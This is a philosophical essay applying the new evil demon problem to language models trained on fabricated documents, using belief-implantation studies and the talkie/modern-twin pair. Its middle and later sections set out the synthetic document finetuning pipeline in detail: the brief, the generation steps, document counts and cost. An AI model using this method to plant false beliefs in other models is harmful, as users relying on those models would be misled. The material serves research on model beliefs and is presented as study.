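# The new evil demon problem and language models trained on false text

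## The argument from the deceived duplicate

The new evil demon problem is an argument in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. It concerns an imaginary thinker whom a powerful deceiver has fooled about nearly everything, but whose inner life exactly matches an ordinary person's. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem*, most epistemologists who have discussed the case share the intuition that the fooled thinker's beliefs are no less justified than the ordinary person's. This intuition poses a problem for any theory on which a belief is justified only if it comes from a reliable source.

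Language models give the problem a practical form. Suppose engineers train one model on fabricated documents that all presuppose that cakes bake at 450°F, and another on accurate documents that give 350°F. When a user asks about oven temperature, each model gives the figure from its documents. The first model is wrong, but is it any less justified than the second? Philosophers developed the demon argument about human beings, and published work that applies it to language models is hard to find, so an answer must start from the original argument and the theories of justification it supports or challenges.

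### Truth, justification and knowledge

A belief is justified when the thinker holds it on a proper basis, and a justified belief can be false. A cook who gets the wrong oven temperature from a misprint in a respected cookbook has a false belief with a good deal of justification. If the cook had instead guessed 350°F and happened to be right, the belief would have been true but unjustified.

Knowledge requires more than justification. Egeland Harouny (2020) recounts in *Internalism and the Nature of Justification* that philosophers long took knowledge to be justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier showed in a three-page article in 1963 that these three conditions are not enough. In Egeland Harouny's illustration, Bob's wife is mistakenly diagnosed with cancer, and on the drive home Bob believes that one person in the car has cancer. His belief is justified, and it is true because Bob himself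 has cancer without realizing it, but he does not know that it is true. Philosophers still disagree about what else knowledge requires, but nearly all agree that it requires truth, so the 450°F model does not know at what temperature cakes bake, though whether it is justified remains open.

### The old demon and the new one

René Descartes introduced the original demon in 1641 as a cunning deceiver who creates the illusion of sky, earth, colours and sounds. His sceptical problem was that people cannot rule out by introspection that they are the demon's victims, so it is hard to see how anyone knows what the external world is like.

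The new problem sets this worry aside by assuming that ordinary people are not deceived and know a great deal. It then compares them with someone who is deceived. Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* uses two characters, Norma and Vicki. Norma walks around a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki, in another possible world, floats in a vat of nutrients while a supercomputer feeds her sensory systems. Everything looks to Vicki just as it does to Norma, and she cannot detect the deception. Almost all of her beliefs about her surroundings are false.

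Vicki is Norma's internal duplicate, meaning that her non-factive mental states match Norma's exactly. A mental state is factive if being in it entails some truth about the outside world. Seeing that there is a tree ahead is factive, because nobody can see that there is a tree where there is none. Seeming to see a tree is non-factive, and Norma and Vicki share that state. Norma sees trees and Vicki only seems to, so they would not count as duplicates if their factive states had to match too.

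### Goldman's reliabilism

The target of the story is process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified only if the kind of process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) observed that people regard beliefs as justified when they come from perception, memory or good reasoning, which are mostly right, and as unjustified when they come from wishful thinking, hunches or hasty generalisation, which are often wrong. He concluded that a belief's justification depends on how reliably the process that causes it produces true beliefs. By a process, he meant a general type of operation inside the thinker that turns inputs into beliefs, and a reliable one can still sometimes produce false beliefs.

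The theory proper consists of two principles:

- A belief is justified if it results immediately from a reliable process that takes no beliefs as inputs (perception is the usual example).
- A belief is justified if it results immediately from a process that does take beliefs as inputs, provided that these beliefs are themselves justified and the process is at least conditionally reliable, which means that enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true.

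Goldman includes the second principle because sound reasoning from false premises cannot be expected to reach the truth. He then adds a closure clause, under which no other beliefs are justified. A belief is therefore justified if and only if it is "well-formed", meaning that it has a history of reliable or conditionally reliable operations behind it. The two principles give conditions under which reliability is enough for justification, and the closure clause adds the disputed claim that reliability is necessary.

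Goldman saw that a reliable history might not be enough to justify a belief either. In his example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at that age and that the memories are inventions. Jones continues to believe his memories. Goldman judged these beliefs unjustified and added the condition that the thinker must have no further reliable process available, such as weighing the evidence already in hand, that would have led to giving the belief up. Information like the parents' story is called a defeater because it removes the justification a belief would otherwise have.

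### The argument, premise by premise

Lehrer and Cohen (1983), in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, supposed that a demon or a malevolent scientist has made human perception, memory and inference unreliable without anyone noticing. Reliabilism implies that beliefs formed in this condition are unjustified. Lehrer and Cohen found that unacceptable. People's experiences and reasonings would be just what they are if no demon existed, and so people would be "just as well justified" in what they believe. A note to the paper by Lehrer and Cohen credits the criticism of reliabilism to Stewart Cohen, who developed it in Cohen (1984), in *Justification and truth*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out in three steps, which come to this:

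1. The deceived duplicate is no less justified than the ordinary thinker.
2. The processes that produce the duplicate's beliefs are unreliable.
3. So a belief can be justified even if the processes that produced it are unreliable.

Much of the support for step 1 is intuitive, but there is also an argument for it. For Lehrer and Cohen, to call a belief justified is to evaluate how well someone has pursued the goal of believing truths and avoiding errors. Vicki has pursued that goal exactly as well as Norma. If her beliefs fit the evidence available to her, she is, in Cohen's words, "not to be held responsible for circumstances beyond [her] ken". Anyone who thinks her reasoning went wrong should be able to say where, but every step in it is also in Norma's reasoning. Some philosophers still reject step 1 and hold that Vicki is merely excused.

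Step 2 seems undeniable given the story. But it conflicts with reliabilism only if what matters is how reliable a process is in the world where the thinker forms the belief. Graham builds this into the definition of "simple reliabilism", on which a belief is justified in a world if and only if the process that produced it reliably produces true beliefs in that world. Goldman had not firmly committed to that reading even in 1979, and later reliabilists have mostly tried to avoid it.

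Step 3 denies only that reliability is necessary for justification, which is a weaker claim than some internalists make it sound. It leaves open whether reliability is sufficient, and whether it matters in some indirect way. John Pollock and Joseph Cruz, whom Graham quotes, concluded from the case that reliability "has nothing to do with epistemic justification", but the three steps do not support that conclusion. Lehrer and Cohen did not draw it either. They kept a connection between justification and reliability, but made it depend on the thinker's own view. On their theory, a belief is justified only if, given everything else the thinker accepts, it is probable that the thinker is reliable about such matters.

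They also conceded that there is some reason to say that victims of deception are not as well justified as they take themselves to be. So they distinguished personal justification, which depends on coherence with what a person actually accepts, from "verific" justification, which depends on coherence with what would remain of it if every error were deleted. Vicki has the first but lacks the second. The 1983 paper thus already suggested that two kinds of standing might be at issue, and that the demon takes away one of them.

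### Equally justified, or justified?

Step 1 only compares Norma's justification with Vicki's. Madison (2021), in *Reliabilists Should Still Fear the Demon*, calls the intuition a "judgment about sameness". The two could be equally justified at any level, including zero, so step 1 would still be true if a sceptic were right and nobody had a justified belief about the external world. To reach step 3, the argument also needs the premise that Norma's beliefs are justified.

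Hardly anyone objects to assuming that Norma has justified beliefs, but the same assumption about a language model needs an argument. Two cookbooks, one printed with 450°F and the other with 350°F, are also equally justified, in the empty sense that neither believes anything. Showing that the two cake models are equally justified therefore does not show that either has any justification.

The human argument can be made less dependent on the bare comparison between a person and their deceived duplicate. *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* (Kelly 2025) uses a non-comparative claim, "Cohen's Verdict", that people deceived by the demon are rational in believing as they do. Cohen also made a second comparison, which *Epistemological Disjunctivism and the New Evil Demon* (Madison 2013) includes in its case for internalism. It concerns two inhabitants of the demon world, one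 a careful reasoner and the other a careless one. Both are hopelessly unreliable, yet the careful one seems better justified. If so, at least some justification exists in the demon world, and reliability cannot explain why the careful reasoner has more of it. The counterpart for language models would be two models trained on the same false corpus, only one of which drew sensible conclusions from it.

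The cake models also differ from Norma and Vicki in that they give different answers. This means they are not duplicates, and step 1 is only about duplicates. Applying the argument here requires either a better-matched pair of models or a broader theory of what justification depends on.

### Mentalism and access internalism

Internalists offer two main kinds of such theories. According to access internalism, justification depends only on what the thinker can become aware of by reflection. According to mentalism, it depends only on the thinker's mental states, whether or not they are accessible to reflection. Feldman and Conee (2001) distinguish the two in *Internalism Defended*, where they call the first "accessibilism" and argue for the second. Their central thesis is that whenever two possible individuals are exactly alike mentally, the same beliefs are justified for them to the same extent.

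Feldman and Conee argued from pairs of cases. Bob and Ray sit in an air-conditioned hotel lobby, and both believe from yesterday's newspaper forecast that the day is very warm. Bob then goes outside and feels the heat, and his belief becomes better justified than Ray's. The temperature has not changed, but it now affects Bob's mind. In another example, Hilary is a brain in a vat with a false, artificially induced memory of eating oatmeal for breakfast. His belief that he ate it is well justified if the memory is vivid and ordinary, but not if it is faint and strikes him as odd. Feldman and Conee said that this pattern supported their view but did not prove it.

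Mentalism and access internalism tend to give the same verdicts about people, since the mental states that seem to matter are mostly ones a person can notice. Their verdicts could differ more often for a language model, if internal states that the model cannot report help produce its answers. A mentalist could count such states toward justification, provided they are mental, but an access internalist could not.

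As Madison points out, the demon intuition is only that thinkers who match internally are equally justified. It doesn't explain why, so neither theory is part of it. Mentalism is one proposed explanation, and its rivals include versions of reliabilism designed to accommodate Vicki.

### How a model comes to hold a claim

A language model gets its claims about the world from text, in stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Nothing in this step compares the text with the world. *AI Deception*, a 2023 survey, points out that where human text contains false claims, a model trained to mimic it has an incentive to learn them. The survey gives the example of the claim that cracking one's knuckles may lead to arthritis,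 and reports that GPT-4, a leading model of that year, answered fewer than 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly on a test of such misconceptions. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but models still learn from text in this way, so prediction yields true claims about the world only so far as the text is true or the model can sort good text from bad.

Finetuning is further training on a smaller, more selective body of material. Developers mostly use it to make a model follow instructions or behave in a certain way, but it can also change what the model treats as fact. In synthetic document finetuning, researchers do this on purpose by training the model on machine-written documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. The 450°F model would learn its oven temperature this way.

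As the word is used here, the model believes that cakes bake at 450°F if it has a stable disposition to answer, reason and act as if that were true. This leaves open whether such a disposition is belief in the full sense. Researchers have used "belief" similarly for some years. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) preferred it to "knowledge", and required an entity with beliefs to be sensitive to new information and to show some logical consistency. In practice, that means checking whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded, rather than 450°F for one wording and 350°F for another, and whether changing one belief changes the others that follow from it.

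Philosophers have asked for more than this. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that even in minds with beliefs, not every state that represents the world is a belief. Beliefs are judged by whether they are true, so a false one is defective as a belief even if it brings benefits, such as more confidence in the kitchen. The paper also remarks that the easiest way to argue that models have beliefs is to start from how much they seem to know. That argument can't directly show that a model believes the 450°F claim, since nobody can know a falsehood. It could at most show that the model is the kind of thing that has beliefs, some of which may be false.

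*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) comes closer to the demon problem because it applies truth, justification and belief to language models as three separate conditions. It treats a model's confidence as a sign of belief and varies the evidence supplied. Models were confident and accurate when the evidence matched the question, and had low confidence when it was irrelevant. This gives some reason to think that a model's confidence responds to the evidence it is given. It does not settle whether a model's beliefs could be justified if its whole training misled it.

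### Do a model's stated beliefs predict what it does?

The working sense of belief would be useless if a model's answers had no bearing on its decisions. Smolin and Wilder tested whether the two are related in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026). They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked for three assessments of how likely something was, one of them a numerical probability, and thirteen yes-or-no decisions, including bets at stated odds and choices with stated penalties for each type of error.

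The hypothesis was that one hidden number per case, *z*, lying between 0 and 1, would account for all sixteen. Smolin and Wilder interpreted *z* as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision *j* they assumed

logit Pr(yes to *j*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* · logit(*z*), with β*ⱼ* > 0,

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The positive slope β*ⱼ* ensures that a stronger belief always makes a "yes" more likely, as it should if *z* is to deserve the name of belief. A more permissive formula could have fitted almost any behaviour and so shown very little. They then estimated *z* from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict others that they had held back.

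This worked well for the most capable models. Predictions put outputs in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. They were fairly accurate even for areas and types of question not used to fit the formula. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models did much worse, and their decisions often changed when the same choice was framed as a bet instead of a probability threshold.

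Beliefs in this sense also vary between runs of a single model. When Smolin and Wilder let two of the models reason aloud several times about the same case, about half of the variation in the probabilities they gave depended on which reasoning came first. A model acquires much of what it treats as true in training, but a particular conversation can change it.

The study dealt with uncertain, one-off judgements, not claims deliberately trained into a model, but one feature of its method is useful for the cake case. The method estimates the hidden number from a model's own outputs, without reference to the right answers, so a model could be consistently wrong and still count as having beliefs. The 450°F model's false claims would not by themselves rule out its having beliefs.

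Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. They measured predictability, and they do not claim to settle what else belief might require. If models have no beliefs, then the two cake models are equally justified only in the way the two cookbooks are, and the demon argument cannot use the comparison as evidence against any theory of justification.

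## When two language models count as duplicates

A same-weights pair consists of two exact copies of a language model, one in a world where its training text is true and the other in a world where the same text is false. These copies would match as closely as Norma and Vicki do. The two cake models match less closely because they are a different-corpus pair, meaning two models of the same design in one world, one trained on mostly true text and the other on misleading text. Someone who asks whether a deceived model is as justified as an undeceived one could have either comparison in mind, but the demon argument directly supports an answer only for the same-weights pair.

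### One set of weights in two worlds

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply models believe implanted claims. One false claim they give as an example is that in January 2025 Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Indonesia is actually a member, and Antara News' *Indonesia turning membership into global influence through BRICS* (2026) describes its president joining fellow BRICS leaders.

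We can build a same-weights pair around this claim by taking a model whose training text ends before January 2025 and finetuning it on thousands of news reports and policy papers that presuppose the withdrawal. (Slocum and colleagues typically used 40,000 documents per claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.) The documents are accurate in a world where Indonesia did withdraw and fabricated in a world where it did not. The training text and its order are the same in both worlds, so training produces the same weights. If the two copies receive the same question, and the random choices made in generating text are also the same, they will give the same answer word for word, but one will be right and the other wrong.

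The Indonesia claim suits this purpose because the model has no earlier text that contradicts it. The cake claim would suit it less well, because a model trained on many recipes giving 350°F could be right about 450°F only in a world where most cookbooks were wrong. It also doesn't matter that a machine writes the documents, since machine-written documents can be accurate. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true facts by the same procedure as 20 false ones.

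If the copies have mental states that depend only on weights and input, then mentalism implies that the two are equally justified in believing that Indonesia withdrew. This leaves open whether identical weights carry identical meanings in different worlds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the deceived counterpart as someone who has shared your non-factive mental states since birth, and these copies have likewise shared every step of their training. That shared history is useful when arguing with a reliabilist like Goldman, for whom a belief's history matters. Two models that reached the same weights from different texts would lack it.

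Unlike Vicki, who is wrong about almost everything around her, the deceived copy is wrong only about one diplomatic event and whatever follows from it. A simple reliabilist could therefore count both copies as justified, because learning from text yields mostly true beliefs in both worlds. The reliabilist could find the deceived copy unjustified only by evaluating a narrower process, such as learning from these particular documents, or if most of the corpus were fabricated.

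The passage of time can produce something similar to putting a copy of a model in another possible world. A model trained before Indonesia joined BRICS could truly answer that Indonesia was not a member, but the same answer from the same weights would be false after it joined. The Internet Encyclopedia discusses a human parallel, which it credits to Juan Comesaña. A person lives normally until the day after her thirtieth birthday, when a demon starts feeding her hallucinations. Intuitively, her new beliefs are no less justified than her old ones. By the same reasoning, the model would not lose justification when Indonesia joined. But if the model has some indication of today's date, the case for its justification gets weaker as the years go by, because it has reason to suspect that its information about memberships is old.

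### What breaks a match

Two running models with identical weights may still not be duplicates, because what a model is processing also depends on its input, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any tools it has used. Suppose both models search the web for Indonesia's status, and one finds reports of a withdrawal while the other finds reports of a summit attended by Indonesia's president. From then on their internal states differ, and the demon argument no longer shows that they are equally justified.

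Slocum and colleagues tested how much such evidence matters. They gave models with implanted claims a made-up scenario in which a web search had just returned a detailed, true account, and the models endorsed the implanted claims much less often. But for most types of claim, a false account swayed the original model, which had no implanted claim, to a similar extent. The corrected models were therefore probably deferring to an authoritative-looking text rather than working out which account was true. Evidence from a user also changed answers, especially when the user presented it with more authority. Argument alone had little effect, and models challenged with a fact that contradicted an implanted claim often found some vague way to accept both.

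Two copies with the same weights remain duplicates as long as they receive the same inputs, whether or not those inputs are true. Suppose a user in the deceived copy's world pastes in a genuine report that Indonesia is a member, while a user in the other world pastes in a forgery with identical wording. The copies are still duplicates, and both now have a defeater. If both ignore it, a mentalist should say that both have become less justified to the same extent. If only one copy receives the report, they are no longer duplicates.

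A search tool that neither copy has used does not affect their internal states, so a mentalist should ignore it. A reliabilist might take it into account, since a search would have corrected one copy's answer and confirmed the other's. Goldman's condition about unused reliable processes does not clearly apply, though, because he meant processes inside the thinker.

### The equal-support premise

The different-corpus pair needs a separate argument. Let M(*x*) stand for all of a thinker's non-factive mental states, and J(*x*, *p*) for how well justified the thinker is in believing *p*. Mentalism implies:

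If M(*a*) = M(*b*), then J(*a*, *p*) = J(*b*, *p*).

Let *a* be the 450°F model and *b* the 350°F model. Their internal states differ, so the principle's "if" clause is false and the principle doesn't apply. They also believe different things, *p* (450°F) and *q* (350°F) respectively. To conclude that J(*a*, *p*) = J(*b*, *q*), a mentalist has to add the equal-support premise, which says that *a*'s mental states support *p* exactly as strongly as *b*'s support *q*.

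The demon argument can settle part of the comparison between *a* and *b*. Consider a third model, *c*, which is an exact copy of *a*, the 450°F model, in a world where cakes do bake best at 450°F. If duplicates are equally justified, then *a* and *c* are equally justified, although only *c* is right. That leaves the comparison between *c* and *b*, which are both right. So a mentalist can't count the 450°F model as less justified merely because its claim is false, but can still do so because the claim has weaker support.

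The two cake models probably aren't duplicates. Before finetuning, the model had already been trained on a lot of text about baking, and Slocum and colleagues class the 450°F claim among their "egregious" falsehoods, which conflict with basic knowledge. In one case, a model trained on the claim considered both temperatures, acknowledged that 350°F was common advice, and still chose 450°F. A model finetuned on accurate documents would not have faced this conflict.

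The 40,000 documents in favour of 450°F do little to make up for this. They would count for a lot if they were independent, but they all elaborate on one brief written by the researchers. Hearing a rumour from a thousand people who got it from the same source gives you little more reason to believe it than hearing it once.

Equal confidence also doesn't imply equal support. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues added a notice to every training document warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones, even though the models could easily recognise that the documents were false when asked directly. A person who believed a story as firmly with such a warning as without it would be badly justified, and it's hard to see why a model would be better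 justified. Tests of how firmly two models hold their claims therefore cannot establish the equal-support premise.

The premise is more plausible when a model's other information favours neither claim. One could finetune two copies of a model on equally many, equally detailed documents, with Indonesia joining BRICS in one set and withdrawing its application in the other. One could roughly check this condition by first asking the original model how probable each claim is. Slocum and colleagues found that a similar measure of prior probability predicted how well implantation worked, with *r*² (the share of variation explained) near 0.6 for most of their tests. Their result concerns what models come to believe rather than what they ought to believe, but a large difference in prior probability would suggest that the model's other information favours one claim.

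Both copies should be finetuned, because finetuning changes more than a single belief. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which covers the cake claim, describes how finetuning biases a model's internal representations towards the implanted subject. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduces this bias. Comparing a finetuned model with an untouched one would confuse the bias with the effect of believing something false.

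### Talkie and its modern twin

Training both models from scratch avoids the problem of earlier text that contradicts the implanted claim. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a real pair trained this way. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. Its "modern twin" has the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of computation, but on recent web pages. In its model listing, talkie-lm offers the twin specifically for controlled comparisons.

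On average, talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests, though the two perform similarly on core language understanding and numeracy. The gap in knowledge is larger, but removing questions that would be anachronistic in 1930 roughly halves it. A model that misses such a question is usually ignorant rather than deceived. If it has never read about the Moon landings, it need not believe that they didn't happen. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor transcription and differences in subject matter explain much of the remaining gap.

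A model's score can also depend on how a test is worded. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested talkie on choosing sensible endings for descriptions of everyday activities. After they removed examples that required modern knowledge, talkie scored 51.2%, against 66.2% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model. They then had another model rewrite some of the examples in older English, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". On these, talkie scored 52.3% and Qwen3-4B only 54.0%. Most of the apparent difference in common sense may therefore have come from unfamiliar language. In *Chronologic* (2026), a set of tests of how well models represent the past, talkie's base model leads every category scored by likelihood. Models trained mainly on recent text can do worse than chance on some tasks because they assign higher probability to modern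 phrasing.

Talkie and its twin are imperfectly matched, partly because some later text slipped into talkie's corpus through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion version has also learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. These leaks affect justification as well as accuracy, because a model trained on text about 1945 has some evidence that its 1930 picture of the world is out of date.

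The leaks seem to be small. Luo and colleagues asked the conversational version of talkie about 1,025 events from after its cutoff, and its answers showed real knowledge of 0.9% of them, or about nine. But its answers showed such knowledge of only 53.3% of the events from before the cutoff, so the test probably misses some leaked facts that talkie can't reproduce. Luo and colleagues had a similar problem with their own model, TypewriterLM, whose training text was supposed to end in 1913. It had information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act because their filter dated some journals by the year the series began.

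Talkie's corpus also contains transcription errors, because all of it had to be transcribed from paper and standard software often garbles old pages. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Talkie may therefore have worse support for some claims than its twin, even where the original pages were just as good. Levine and colleagues also used modern Claude models to help train talkie's conversational version. Comparing the two base models, which have had no conversational training, avoids this problem.

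Telling a modern model to speak as if it lived in the past does not work well as a way to get a pair, though it would be easier. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports unconvincing results. For some models, as many as 20% of responses contained disclaimers, such as a remark that the model was unfamiliar with something "as of 1914". A modern model playing a part also still has its modern information.

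### Outdated text and fabricated text

Most of the people who wrote talkie's corpus were presumably trying to tell the truth. Some of what they wrote has since become false. A reference book from 1930, for example, would have correctly given the number of US states as 48. Other claims were honest mistakes even then, such as the common view among geologists that the continents do not move. The documents behind the 450°F model, however, were created to implant a claim that the researchers knew to be false.

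On mentalism, the writers' honesty cannot directly affect the model's justification. If a forger and an honest reporter wrote the same words, training on either text would produce the same weights. But honest and fabricated corpora usually differ in content. Honest authors often make different mistakes and correct one another, so a corpus like talkie's contains disagreements and the reasons behind them, whereas fabricated documents are made to agree. Slocum and colleagues found that this kind of consistency helped to implant claims, but that it made no difference whether the claims were attributed to real institutions, fictional ones or none. A mentalist could therefore think that talkie's belief in fixed continents is better supported than the other model's belief in 450°F, without giving any weight to the writers' motives.

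For a reliabilist, honesty matters because people who try to report the truth do so more often than people who try to deceive. Learning from honest text written in 1930 is still a fairly reliable way to form beliefs about arithmetic, ancient history or the boiling point of water, but a poor way to find out who governs Germany today.

One might object that training on fabricated documents is closer to brainwashing than to deception. The Internet Encyclopedia cites Robert Audi's point that a demon's victim seems to have more in favor of her beliefs than a brainwashed person does, although both may be blameless and neither is reliable. The victim at least has experiences that appear to support her beliefs. If the objection is that training changes a model's weights without its assent, it applies equally to talkie, its twin and every other language model. The objection would be more persuasive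 for a model trained on repetitions of a bare assertion. Slocum and colleagues' documents also gave background and apparent reasons for the implanted claims, so a model trained on them may have something that functions as misleading evidence.

### Provisional verdicts

The verdicts below assume that the models have beliefs that can be justified. They could change with a fuller account of what counts as a model's evidence and which process has to be reliable.

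| Pair | Mentalism | Simple reliabilism |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, with the Indonesia documents true in one world and false in the other | Equally justified, as long as their inputs match | Equally justified if the process is learning from text in general; only the undeceived copy is justified if it is learning from these documents |
| Models finetuned on 350°F and 450°F | No verdict without the equal-support premise, which probably fails here in favour of 350°F | Both may be justified if the process is learning from text in general; only the 350°F model is if it is learning from the finetuning documents |
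| Talkie and its modern twin | Equally justified only on topics where their support is equally good | Both may be justified on matters that have not changed; talkie is not on current affairs |

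## What training on fabricated documents leaves inside a model

All of these verdicts assume that training on fabricated documents gives a model a belief. It might only teach the model to repeat a sentence, or to keep up a pretence that it drops under pressure. In either case, the model would have no false belief that could be justified or unjustified. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, April 2025) set out the method, building on earlier versions of it. In October 2025, Slocum and colleagues examined much more closely how far the implanted claims behave like a model's ordinary knowledge.

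### From a brief to a trained model

The method starts from a brief of several paragraphs, which describes a world where the chosen claim is true. The brief also has to settle some of the claim's consequences. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, would a year on Earth be a different length? If the brief left that open, different documents might answer it differently. The remaining steps are:

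1. The researchers draw a set of key facts from the brief.
2. For each key fact, a language model lists types of document that might naturally mention it, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
3. The language model develops each type into more specific ideas and writes several documents for each idea.
4. It then criticises and rewrites each document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the brief.
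5. The researchers train the target model to predict the text of the documents, as in pretraining.

Slocum and colleagues mixed ordinary web pages into the training data and put a short tag at the top of every fabricated document, without training the model to produce the tag. The model could then learn to bring up the documents' subject after seeing the tag instead of all the time. Without these measures, a model trained on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug when a user asked only how regulators assess treatments for rare neurological diseases.

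A typical document was about 500 tokens long, so the usual set of 40,000 documents contained 20 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the text talkie was trained on. Generating the set cost about $80. Models typically began to accept a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and additional documents helped most with the least plausible claims.

Wang and colleagues first reported that the rewriting step greatly strengthened belief, but corrected this in June 2025. Because of a bug, the language model had written its first drafts without seeing the brief, so some drafts contradicted it, and rewriting had fixed those contradictions. With the bug fixed, rewriting helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues later found that making the documents look realistic mattered much less than making them support the claim directly.

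The method also works for true claims. Wang and colleagues collected real news reports about events after a model's training cutoff (the date at which its training text ends) and compared them with synthetic documents about the same sort of events. Given equal amounts of text, the model learned about as well from the synthetic documents as from the real ones. Models therefore seem to learn from synthetic documents in much the same way as they learn from the news, which makes it harder to dismiss implanted claims as a peculiarity of synthetic text.

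### Four grades of plausibility

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They sorted the claims by how strongly each conflicted with what the model had already learned.

| Grade | Claims | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic knowledge |
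| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until they are three or four | Sounds plausible, but contradicts knowledge on inspection |
| Events before the cutoff | 5 | In August 2022 Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution (they voted to keep them) | Contradicts reports of one event |
| Events after the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad government failed in December 2024 (it succeeded) | None |

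For comparison, the researchers also tried to produce the same beliefs by prompting and by mechanistic editing. For prompting, they wrote 20 sets of instructions meant to convince the model of the claim and kept the most effective set. Mechanistic editing changes particular weights to replace one association, such as the one between cakes and 350°F, with another. It did badly on almost every test. Prompting is the more instructive comparison because a prompted model has the same weights as the original and may be acting as if the claim were true without believing it.

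In most of the behavioural tests, another language model judged whether each response fitted the implanted claim or the truth, and the researchers set aside responses that were too ambiguous to classify. A high score therefore means that a large share of the classifiable responses fitted the claim. Scores for events after the cutoff also need some caution, because the researchers had chosen surprising real events. The false versions often sounded likelier, and the model's responses fitted many of them even before it was trained on the fabricated documents.

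### Using a claim in other tasks

A model that merely repeated a sentence would give the 450°F figure only when asked about cakes. Slocum and colleagues looked for wider effects with three kinds of task. In the first, they gave the model a practical job to which the claim was relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven. In the second, they asked about a consequence of the claim without mentioning it, such as what safety procedures a commercial bakery needs. In the third, they asked for a rough numerical estimate of something several steps removed from the claim, such as a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

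The finetuned models regularly used the implanted claims in all three, though they used egregious claims less often in the practical jobs. One model had been trained on the claim that financial traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to estimate the tuition income of certain graduate programmes, it explained the demand for them partly by citing fictional brain-imaging studies from its brief. Another, trained on the inverse cube law, used the law when estimating how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

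These wider effects depended on the variety of the documents. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 and varied how many distinct prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the brief. Variety hardly affected answers to direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents did much better on indirect ones. A model can thus learn what to answer from repetition alone, but variety helps it connect the answer with the rest of what it has learned. This gives some support to the earlier distinction between misleading a model and drilling a bare assertion into it.

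*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026), however, reports that synthetic documents changed the sentiment of models' answers to direct questions but did not change their behaviour in downstream tasks. This may be compatible with the earlier results. Code for an oven has to contain some temperature, so a model that has learned a new figure will probably use it, whereas a more favourable attitude to something need not lead to any particular action. Still, it would be unsafe to infer from a model's direct answers that an implanted claim will guide what it does.

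*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* investigates whether implanting one claim also changes a model's belief in related claims. For example, a model trained to believe in a newly discovered planet might become more confident that astronomy textbooks will be updated. The bakery and exoplanet answers suggest that implanted claims can have such effects, at least while a model is working on a related problem. If they do, the 450°F model has a few false beliefs that support one another, which makes it somewhat more like Vicki than a model with a single error would be.

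However, prompted models also did well on the indirect tasks. An actor playing a baker who uses a 450°F oven could write suitable oven code and budget for extra repairs without believing any of it. The researchers had to put the models under pressure to rule out such pretence.

### Challenge, debate and longer reasoning

In one test, Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The warning barely affected most finetuned models. The one trained on the Kansas claim answered that "according to verified information" voters had passed the amendment, and gave the invented result of 52% to 48%. Given the same warning, the prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected the amendment.

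In another test, a second language model argued against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while finetuned models mostly maintained it, except for some egregious claims. The finetuned models also often tried to persuade the second model by citing details from the brief. This persistence may be a defect in the model's reasoning, but it is hard to explain as mere compliance with an instruction.

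Slocum and colleagues ran the best test of whether finetuned models are only pretending to believe a falsehood. They placed models in scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm, so a model that was pretending would have to either drop the pretence or go against its training to avoid harm. A model explicitly instructed to pretend then gave the false answer much less often. For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, finetuned models gave it considerably more often than the pretending model did, as we would expect if they were trying to help but were mistaken about the facts.

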